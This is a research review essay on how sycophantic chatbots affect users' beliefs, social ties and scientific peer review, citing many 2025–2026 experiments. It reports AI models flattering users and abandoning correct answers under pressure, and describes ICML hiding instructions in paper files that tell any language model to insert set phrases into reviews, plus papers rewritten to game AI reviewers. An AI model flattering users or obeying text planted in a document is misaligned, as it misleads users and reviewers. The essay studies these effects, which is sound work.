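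Few experts predicted this result. Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to favour people's leanings, but 82% also expected conversations with it to push people apart. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones. Most of the few who predicted convergence wrongly thought that flattery would backfire and that more of it would therefore bring people closer together. Only six of the 249 foresaw both that the chatbot would bring people together and that flattery would work against this.

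Those forecasts suggest that auditing what a chatbot says is not a reliable way to predict how it will affect people's beliefs and decisions. Nearly all the experts knew what the chatbot would say, but most still got its effect wrong because they did not allow for how much useful information would accompany the agreement.

### Reconciling the results

Much of the conflict disappears when we account for the studies' different comparison groups. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who talked to the ordinary one. If they had left out the group without a chat, they would have correctly reported that sycophancy polarises people. Cheng and colleagues made that kind of comparison, between approval and disapproval. Their finding and the convergence after ordinary chats can both be true, because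 an adviser can be worse than a more critical one and still be better than none.

The subject matters as well. A chatbot has plenty of information about tax schedules and the risks of shares, so it can tell people things they had overlooked. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account. The user is mostly missing the other person's side, which the chatbot can only guess at or ask about. This difference in available information probably explains more than whether a decision is moral. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks concerned what to do next with a few dollars, while Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they had behaved badly. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or pride is involved.

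Many people have such conversations. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. In South Korea, a government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI found that 44% had used it for mental health or counselling. The Korean blogger Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees") that 18% of that group had followed its advice on a major decision such as leaving a job or a partner.

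Money could be another reason for the difference. A person who overstates how right she was on a seven-point scale loses nothing, whereas most of the 30 decisions had a financial cost. People may enjoy flattery but set it aside when they have to pay for a mistake. Nobody has tested this by running the same conversation with and without money at stake. If it is true, it offers little reassurance about public questions, because a citizen who is wrong about vaccines or inflation rarely suffers directly from the error.

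The harmful results came from exaggerated chatbots in the political experiments, but not in the others. The approving chatbot in the live quarrels resembled commercial products, and players of the number game had the lowest rate of discovery with an ordinary model. Those players had only the chatbot's examples to go on, as in Chandra and colleagues' model, and no arguments of their own for it to add to. An experiment on real quarrels that included an ordinary chatbot and a group without any chat would be more informative than another comparison of flattery with criticism.

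What people became surer of also matters for the second step. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that their final choice was the best one, but no more certain that the side they had first leaned towards was correct. They had grown surer of an answer that had shifted slightly from their first view. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but apparently improved accuracy less, which is a mild form of the harm that the second step describes.

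In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same small OpenAI model. One version was told to prioritise accuracy over agreement, one had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence usually rose. It fell in 14% of discussions with the version told to prioritise accuracy, compared with only 4% for the version with no special instructions.

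The study had no group without an AI, so the general rise in confidence may come simply from discussing a subject. The rarity of doubt is more informative, because someone who holds a false belief usually has to become less sure of it before giving it up. People became less sure after about one in 28 discussions with the ordinary chatbot.

### Do people want more agreement?

If users reward flattery, companies have a reason to supply more of it, and today's results would soon be out of date. Cheng and colleagues believe this incentive exists. Their participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair".

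Lee describes a similar result from an experiment that the psychologists Hall and Hart published in October 2026. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot resembled the validating one in all these respects. Hall and Hart did not measure whether anybody made a better decision, so it is unclear whether those who felt they had learned more were right.

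In both of these experiments, people met only one chatbot and then rated it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment closer to a real choice, in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Afterwards, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected if people had no preference. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

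Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, slightly disliked extra flattery. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a request that could affect which chatbot they got. But they were over 5 percentage points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again when it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o, so they cared more about having a better model than about how much it flattered them.

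Naveed and Fain tested four versions of a chatbot, one accurate and critical, one ordinary and two sycophantic. Participants rated the accurate version lowest for respect, at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also least satisfied with the accurate version, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction or trust.

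The studies' findings are mostly consistent once it is clear which chatbots they compared. People prefer an ordinary chatbot to a critical one, and they gain little from one that flatters more than usual. The finding that 55% chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one fits this pattern, because ordinary chatbots already lean towards the user and a truly neutral one may seem cold by comparison. Competition is therefore unlikely to keep increasing flattery, but it does penalise a company that makes its chatbot noticeably more critical, so the present level may last.

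This has a drawback that users cannot easily see. In a separate test, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly press each version to accept a wrong or alternative answer. At the end, the accurate version still gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. On neutral questions, all four versions did about equally well. People gave the lowest ratings to the version least likely to drop a correct answer under pressure. Nobody in the discussions saw these scores, so they did not knowingly choose errors.

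The accurate version looked less valuable in a second experiment, in which 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. They revised their drafts more after feedback from the accurate version than from the mildly sycophantic one, adding 15 words on average instead of 7, but the final emails were no better. The emails may have been too short to leave much room for improvement.

### Warmth without agreement

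Companies might be able to build chatbots that people enjoy but that don't give one-sided evidence. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement. People tended to judge a chatbot favourably when they saw excitement in it and unfavourably when they saw obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed.

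This may be why extra sycophancy gains so little approval. Telling a chatbot to be more sycophantic probably makes it both more enthusiastic and more fawning, and the fawning offsets the enthusiasm. It also suggests that an enthusiastic chatbot could raise objections without losing its users, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that validation made the chatbot enjoyable, while one-sided facts made users' views more extreme.

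There is still little evidence that this would work. Rehani and colleagues also found that people consistently associated sycophancy with empathy, so training a chatbot to be warm could make it more agreeable. Naveed and Fain told their accurate version to remain respectful, but people found it less respectful than the other versions. They could not separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. The obvious next experiment would hold warmth constant and vary only the share of opposing arguments.

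### What companies supply

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether their ordinary chatbot was typical of the market. They sent the 60 opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less one-sided than the chatbot in the experiment, and all were less one-sided than its more sycophantic version. The first few models they tested were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but there was no statistically significant trend among models released since 2024. Even if the slight drift toward one-sidedness were real, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the more sycophantic version.

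This is reasonable evidence against a race towards ever more flattery, at least up to spring 2026. But it covers only first replies to questions about economic decisions, from models with no memory of the user. Conlon and Schwardmann also counted replies rated as having no arguments on either side, about a quarter of the total, as perfectly balanced, which may make models look more alike than they are. A model could also keep the same balance of arguments about savings while becoming more likely to take the user's side in a quarrel.

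The study also examined who uses AI, because average effects would mislead if the most susceptible people used it most. People who used AI at least weekly showed more convergence after a chat than people who used it less. When participants had to choose which decisions to discuss with a chatbot, they favoured complex ones and ones with a right answer, and were less keen to discuss moral ones. Both patterns are reassuring, although the second comes from an experiment that limited participants to a few conversations, and people with unlimited access at home can discuss both practical and moral decisions.

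Averages can also hide a minority with strong preferences. When OpenAI announced in the summer of 2025 that GPT-5 would replace GPT-4o, many users complained angrily that the new model was cold. According to Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*, the company announced GPT-4o's return within 24 hours and also made GPT-5 more agreeable. In this case, a vocal group changed what everyone else could use. The two models had scored the same on requests for advice in Cheng and colleagues' audit, so the users who protested probably missed GPT-4o's warmth more than its agreement.

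## What weeks of use do to people's contact with critics

After a chatbot tells someone she was right, a friend may still tell her she was wrong. The third of the five steps, in which users consult critics less, would remove this safeguard. The randomised experiments that come closest to testing this step lasted two to eight weeks.

### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance. In one of the studies, participants chose between three chatbots, and 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

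The other studies explain why a flattering chatbot might compete with friends. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much they would value different kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They valued care and encouragement much more from a person (d = 0.77 and 0.64), but valued practical information about equally from both. Another 391 people discussed such a situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one no higher for information, but higher for care and encouragement, which the first group had valued more from a person.

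In the next study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask about their situation, discussed it with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how talking to that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). The second result matters for the third step because someone who considers a matter settled has less reason to raise it with a friend who might object. The researchers did not check whether people later had the conversation.

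The longest of the five studies lasted three weeks and included 1,364 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it about topics such as relationships and career decisions. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o, and the neutral chatbot's replies went through the model a second time to remove any remaining approval. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

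| Measure | Difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | −0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |

The preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale, so people were nearly as inclined to ask the sycophantic chatbot as to ask someone close to them. Satisfaction with social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. These effects are small, and people spent as much time with others as before.

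Ibrahim and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the change in preference came through the chatbot's other effects on people. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of the change, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good afterwards for 34%. The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap, as someone who feels understood usually feels better too. These estimates are less secure than the main result because the researchers randomised the chatbots but not the feelings, so some other difference between people could explain both the feelings and the change in preference.

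The sycophantic group's preference moved towards the chatbot, but certainty did not explain the change. People in that group were surer of their views than people in the challenging group, but not measurably surer than those in the neutral group. In the five steps, people consult critics less (the third step) because they have grown surer (the second). Here, the third step may have happened without the second.

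A similar analysis suggests why people were less satisfied with their social lives. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points, and its narrowing accounted for 41% of the loss of satisfaction. The gap narrowed because the sycophantic chatbot made people feel understood without effort, not because their friends had become noticeably worse at understanding them.

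The most reassuring result for error-correction concerns intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. After three weeks of flattery, people were as intellectually humble as the neutral group. The researchers also had 1,099 people each discuss a conflict with a chatbot in a single conversation. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels had no neutral group, and this result suggests that some of the large gap they found came from criticism making people less sure.

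After three weeks, people whose chatbot challenged them felt less understood and found the conversations less helpful than people whose chatbot was sycophantic, but their emotional well-being was about the same. A company that made its chatbot more critical might therefore make users less satisfied with it without harming their well-being.

Commercial chatbots likely affect the preference for friends by less than 0.37 points, because they probably fall somewhere between the purified neutral version and the one told to be sycophantic. The experiment can't show whether even the neutral chatbot drew people away from their friends, because the group without a chatbot had nothing to rate each week.

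### Two weeks without any assistant

A more direct test is to take chatbots away from people who already use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned participants to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty such services.

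Participants who gave up AI for two weeks met people in person more often than the comparison group, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt slightly less lonely, by 0.10. The two groups spent about the same amount of time working. The gap in daily social contact kept widening over the two weeks.

When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% reported little or no change. But in about 8% of answers, people said they turned to friends, relatives, colleagues or others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Such conversations also give the other person a chance to object. A colleague asked only to help with a spreadsheet may notice that the plan behind it makes no sense.

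Most of these people had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. So the displacement probably has little to do with flattery. This fits the three-week study, in which a more agreeable chatbot did not change how much time people spent with others. Having an assistant at all seems to affect the amount of contact people have with others more than its agreeableness does, though agreeableness affects how satisfying that contact feels. If so, removing sycophancy would leave much of the third step in place, as it would in the knowledge-collapse model.

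Everyone in the experiment knew what they had given up, and they reported on their own social lives, so some may have reported an improvement because they expected one. Zhao and colleagues also did not count how often anyone disagreed with the participants, and no other trial in this section did either, although the third step is about that disagreement. Someone who sees more of her friends may hear more objections, or she may hear her own opinions from friends who share them.

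### Companion chatbots

Displacement of human contact should be clearest with companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend or partner. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to the chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but not after three.

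In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents in the Replika group had kept using it, compared with 62% in the word-game group who had kept playing. This is good evidence that using a companion chatbot doesn't become a habit for the average person within three weeks. It is weaker evidence that such chatbots don't affect relationships, because a trial with about 78 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would probably have missed effects as small as those that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

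People who choose a companion may respond differently. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start tended to still be heavy users at the second survey and relied on it more for companionship. Heavier users at the second survey also spent less time with people in person.

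The study by Zhang and colleagues covered a year, much longer than any of the trials, but it was not an experiment. They recorded time with other people only at the second survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already isolated, rather than becoming isolated by using them. Use did not always escalate, either, since about a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI.

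### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest randomised trial, which concerns political opinion. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the same unmodified chatbot followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

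Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because they put people into openly persuasive conversations, which a real chatbot can't force anyone to have.

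The chatbot argued against what people believed, so this study tested covert persuasion rather than validation. Eight weeks of validation might leave a user's position unchanged but make her harder to talk out of it. The reason Velez and colleagues give for reassurance also doesn't apply to validation, because people don't need to be forced to talk to a chatbot that tells them they are right.

The trial somewhat weakens the hypothesis that AI will improve error-correction. If covert argument hardly persuades people, an assistant that slips corrections into everyday answers may not do much better. Open argument works, but the people who most need it have to agree to it. Covert argument may have had little effect partly because people encountered little of it, since many seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

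*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes closer to testing validation. In the study, an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. Attempts to weaken those views made people less confident for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found that affirming chatbots made people more certain within one session. Given these conflicting results, it is unclear whether political validation has any effect that could build up over time.

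### Why weeks do not simply add up to decades

Effects present after three weeks may fade, level off or keep growing, and a single trial can show all three patterns. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act eager to build a relationship with the user and others cold and formal. Such eagerness isn't the same as sycophancy, but the trial tracked people closely enough to show how the effects of that eagerness developed.

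At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Differences in reliance grew instead. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the model more than those who discussed politics, by 7.2 points after one week and 10.1 after four. The warmer versions also made people see the model as more like a friend within a week, and that view hardly changed afterward. Someone who had measured only engagement would have predicted that all these effects would fade.

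The preference that Ibrahim and colleagues measured appeared early and then held steady for the rest of the three weeks. It seems to have levelled off, though three weeks is too short to detect a slow drift. The table carries their 0.37-point shift forward ten years under five assumptions. It illustrates how much the result depends on the assumption, and none of its rows is a forecast.

| Assumption | Shift after ten years, in points |
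|---|---|
| It shrinks by 2% a month | 0.03 |
| It stays the same | 0.37 |
| Each month of use adds 0.37, and 40% of the total carries over to the next month | 0.62 |
| It grows by 2% a month | 4.0 |
| Every three weeks add another 0.37, and nothing fades | 64 |

The last row is impossible on a seven-point scale, so the effect can't accumulate in full for long. The 40% in the third row comes from a different kind of effect, the opinion change after a persuasive conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of that change remained a month later. If the preference for chatbots faded at the same rate while continued use renewed it, it would level off within a few months at less than twice its original size.

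The final values in the two rows with a 2% monthly change differ by more than a hundredfold. But in the first month, each row differs from no change by less than 0.01 points, which is too little for a trial of this size to detect. Running the same experiment with more people would help little; researchers would instead need to follow the participants for years.

Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while hours of daily use made no difference to the size of the reduction. This could be because the effects of AI build up over years as people arrange their lives around it, or because people who signed up early had always differed from those who came later.

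The chatbots themselves will change. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. That rate can't continue for ten years, and people in the trial preferred moderate warmth to the strongest version, so companies have some reason to stop increasing it. Memory may matter less than expected. Ibrahim and colleagues wiped their chatbots' memory after every conversation, which real products often don't do, but when Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some people a model that kept memory between conversations, it made little difference to most outcomes.

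A harder problem is that all these trials recruited adults, who had learned whom to ask for advice before chatbots existed. When they give up AI for two weeks, they can go back to asking those people. A child who has confided in a chatbot since the age of eight may never have formed that habit. But she may also learn early that chatbots flatter, and discount their flattery more readily than her parents do. According to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, roughly three quarters of American teenagers have already used an AI companion, so researchers could start following young users now.

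Trials also assign chatbots to individuals, so a participant with a sycophantic chatbot still has friends whose habits haven't changed, and who may ask what is wrong and say what they think. If most of her friends also took their problems to chatbots, they might ask less often and have less practice at disagreeing kindly. Trials of this kind would not detect this effect even if they ran for ten years. To detect it, researchers would have to give or withhold chatbots for whole schools or workplaces and compare how people in them deal with one another's mistakes.

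## Peer review and the checking of science

In the fourth of the five steps, institutions of disagreement receive less or weaker criticism. Peer review has the best records for testing this step, mainly because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, publishes reviews of rejected as well as accepted papers. AI researchers probably started using chatbots earlier than most scholars, so other fields may be some way behind.

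### How conference review works

In AI research, conferences do much of what journals do elsewhere. Authors submit papers by a fixed date, and the organisers send each paper to about four reviewers, who don't know who wrote it. Each reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, asks questions and gives a score, which at ICLR ranges from 1 to 10. The authors reply and the reviewers discuss the paper. A senior researcher called an area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection in a meta-review.

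ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018, according to *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). For 2026, ICLR reports 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, an average of about 4.2 reviews per reviewer. It accepted 5,355 papers, about 27%.

AI reviewing has to be compared with human reviewing, which was unreliable at conferences long before chatbots. In 2014, two independent committees at another AI conference, NeurIPS, disagreed on about 25% of decisions, according to Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, that means the other would reject half the papers that one accepts. *FLAWS* (2025) notes from controlled studies that expert reviewers can also overlook major errors and recommend acceptance.

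### How much of the reviewing AI now does

In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (November 2025) estimated that AI wrote 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews entirely and contributed to more than half of all the reviews. Pangram sells AI-detection software, and the post urges conferences and publishers to adopt such detection, so the company benefits from a high estimate.

The error rates also come from the company itself. Its detector classed none of the reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, as fully AI-written. The company quotes a rate of one false alarm in 10,000, which would produce only about eight among 76,000 reviews. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 21%, unless people have since started to write like chatbots. A more serious limit is that the detector examines only wording, so it may not distinguish a reviewer who read the paper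 closely and asked a chatbot to write up her notes from one who pasted in the file and copied the reply.

ICLR used AI-text detectors cautiously. It ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written, but left the chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) went further and assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI, choosing only people who had said they would accept it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid from human readers an instruction in each paper's file for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. They found that 506 people had broken the rule in a total of 795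 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. Of those people, 398 were the designated reviewers for submitted papers, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2% of submissions.

The trap caught only people who gave the file to a chatbot and copied the answer without noticing the odd phrases, so the true number of violations was probably higher. The episode shows that reviewers broke their promises, but not whether their reviews were poor, because the organisers said they were not judging quality. Enforcement also hindered error-correction. ICML deleted the offending reviews, so some area chairs had to look for replacements, and it rejected papers for reasons unrelated to their merit.

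### More generous to weak papers

According to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, an early analysis of ICLR 2024 reviews reported that AI assistance raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. That result is now mostly of historical interest, since chatbots were much weaker then and later work shows where AI-assisted reviews are more generous.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, using vocabulary to identify AI-assisted text. AI-assisted reviewers' apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers mostly disappeared when the researchers compared different reviews of the same paper. Before that comparison, AI-assisted reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, and papers written without much AI 0.25 points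 higher.

AI-assisted reviews were still more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not the papers themselves were AI-assisted. Where a separate human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. There was no gap for good papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group but only 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more from this leniency even though it didn't depend on how they were written. This is a problem for error-correction because weak papers are the ones that most need someone to object.

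Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers by itself. Nearly all its scores fell between 6 and 7, however good the paper was. The study counts any score above 5 as favouring acceptance, so these reviews would have recommended accepting almost every paper. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews. Current models may not bunch their scores this way, but at least some slightly later models still gave inflated scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a sample of 60 papers, scores averaged 7.3 from GPT reviewers and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from people.

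When Sharma and colleagues gave the same GPT-4o the area chair's job, it read the human reviews of 230 papers and recommended accepting 44, whereas the real chairs had accepted 107. But at the same reviewer scores, chairs who wrote their meta-reviews with AI help were more likely to accept a paper than unaided chairs. The odds of acceptance were about 1.24 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 55%. So these chairs were evidently not just copying a chatbot's verdict. By 2025, up to 49% of ICLR's meta-reviews showed signs of substantial AI involvement.

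### Four reviewers who think alike

Having several reviewers helps to the extent that they notice different things. Baumann and colleagues compared the content and wording of reviews across ICLR 2026 and found that fully AI-written reviews resembled each other slightly more than the rest did (d = 0.29). The difference was much larger in their test on 60 papers, where AI reviewers often asked the same stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1%.

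The AI reviewers' judgements were not independent, so their similar wording may not be harmless. Their scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. If the AI reviewers share bias and not insight, averaging four of them removes about as much error as averaging 1.6 independent reviewers, and adding more could never match more than about two. This is the jury problem again, caused by common training instead of copying. Human reviewers have many biases too, but Baumann and colleagues argue that these differ from person to person and partly cancel.

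They also tested how well each kind of review predicts the final decision, using 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one AI review. Their measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1. Human scores reached 0.822 and AI scores 0.710.

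Some of that gap probably has little to do with judgement. Reviews influence the decisions they are supposed to predict, and ICLR had told area chairs which reviews looked fully AI-written, so the chairs may have discounted them. The human averages were also steadier because they drew on more reviews. If AI reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews, at least one of them by AI, would have an average of about 1.4 AI reviews and 2.6 human ones. For the two previous years, Sharma and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 78% of human reviews and 74% of AI-assisted ones falling on the same side as the final decision. A review can also match the committee's decision and still be wrong about the paper.

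### Whom a sycophantic reviewer's assistant would please

Emi noticed that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and suggested that sycophancy might be the reason. This explanation doesn't fit well, because a sycophantic chatbot agrees with its user, who in peer review is the reviewer, not the author. A reviewer who says he dislikes a paper should get help attacking it, so sycophancy would make hostile reviewers harsher as well as friendly ones kinder.

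The leniency towards authors must have another source. Chatbots may be agreeing with the paper itself, since a reviewer who pastes it in without comment supplies no other opinion, and papers are written to persuade readers that the work is important. Another possibility is that chatbots treat whoever supplies a draft as its author, since many people who ask for an opinion on a paper did write it. Researchers could test both ideas by giving a chatbot the same paper while posing as its author, as a neutral reviewer and as a reviewer who thinks it is poor.

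The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Training a chatbot to contradict its users more often would not necessarily make it stricter with people who aren't its users. The harm also arises differently here. Criticism can weaken at the fourth step because critics have handed part of their work to chatbots, even if no author has become more confident or avoided her critics. Validation in the usual sense happens earlier, when an author asks a chatbot whether her draft is ready to submit.

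### Rewriting papers to please AI

Authors can learn what raises AI reviewers' scores. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite the 60 papers, using the papers' AI reviews but adding no experiments. This cost about 25 cents a paper. Across 24 combinations of instructions and models, AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. Some edits may have made papers clearer, but many only added hedging or emphatic words, and some of the more substantial edits offered interpretations that the results didn't support. The same rewriting methods worked on AI reviewers from two companies, whereas a trick that pleases one human reviewer may annoy another.

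The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average similarity of their abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529, a large effect (d = 1.02). Only the style narrowed, because the research itself stayed the same. Topics would narrow too if researchers chose questions that AI reviewers score highly, but an experiment on finished papers cannot test whether they do.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and institutional records on such moves and countermoves. They found good evidence that AI is increasing the production of papers and reviews, that authors can manipulate AI reviewers, and that conferences are responding. They found much weaker evidence that the resulting papers and reviews shape later research. Stronger evidence of that influence would be needed to support the fifth step, in which errors last longer.

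### AI as an extra critic

Conferences have also used AI to improve or add to human criticism, and the best experiment on peer review tested one such use. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from an AI system. About an hour after a review was submitted, the system could privately flag vague complaints, questions already answered in the paper, or unprofessional remarks. Reviewers were free to ignore the feedback.

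Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Some reviews selected for feedback got none, mostly because they needed none. Counting those too, at least 22% changed, still more than twice the control rate. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with authors, and those who received feedback were more likely to change their scores after the authors replied.

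This matters for one of Longino's conditions, that a community must respond to criticism, because an author can do little with a complaint that her work is "not novel". But the system commented only on points the reviewer had already made, so while it made those objections more usable, it could not supply any that the reviewer had missed.

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried that in its 2026 round. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received an AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and gave no scores. The system produced them all in under a day, for less than a dollar a paper. It examined each paper in five stages, could run code to check calculations, and criticised its own draft before finalising the review.

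Biswas and colleagues then collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, who rated reviews on five-point scales. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points nobody had considered. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and contain technical errors. Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

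Answering was voluntary, and the answers measured opinions of the reviews rather than how many errors the reviews found. Only 14% of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Still, human and AI reviewers seem to miss different things, so adding an AI reviewer can help. If the conference had used the same system to replace a human reviewer, each paper would have lost points that only people notice.

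AI criticism may help most where human critics are scarce. *When AI Whispered to Thousands of Papers* (Yanjiang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with over 31,000 preprints (papers posted before formal review), in which AI feedback raised revision rates by 12.55%. The benefit was greatest for early-career scientists and those from underrepresented regions, who have fewer colleagues to ask.

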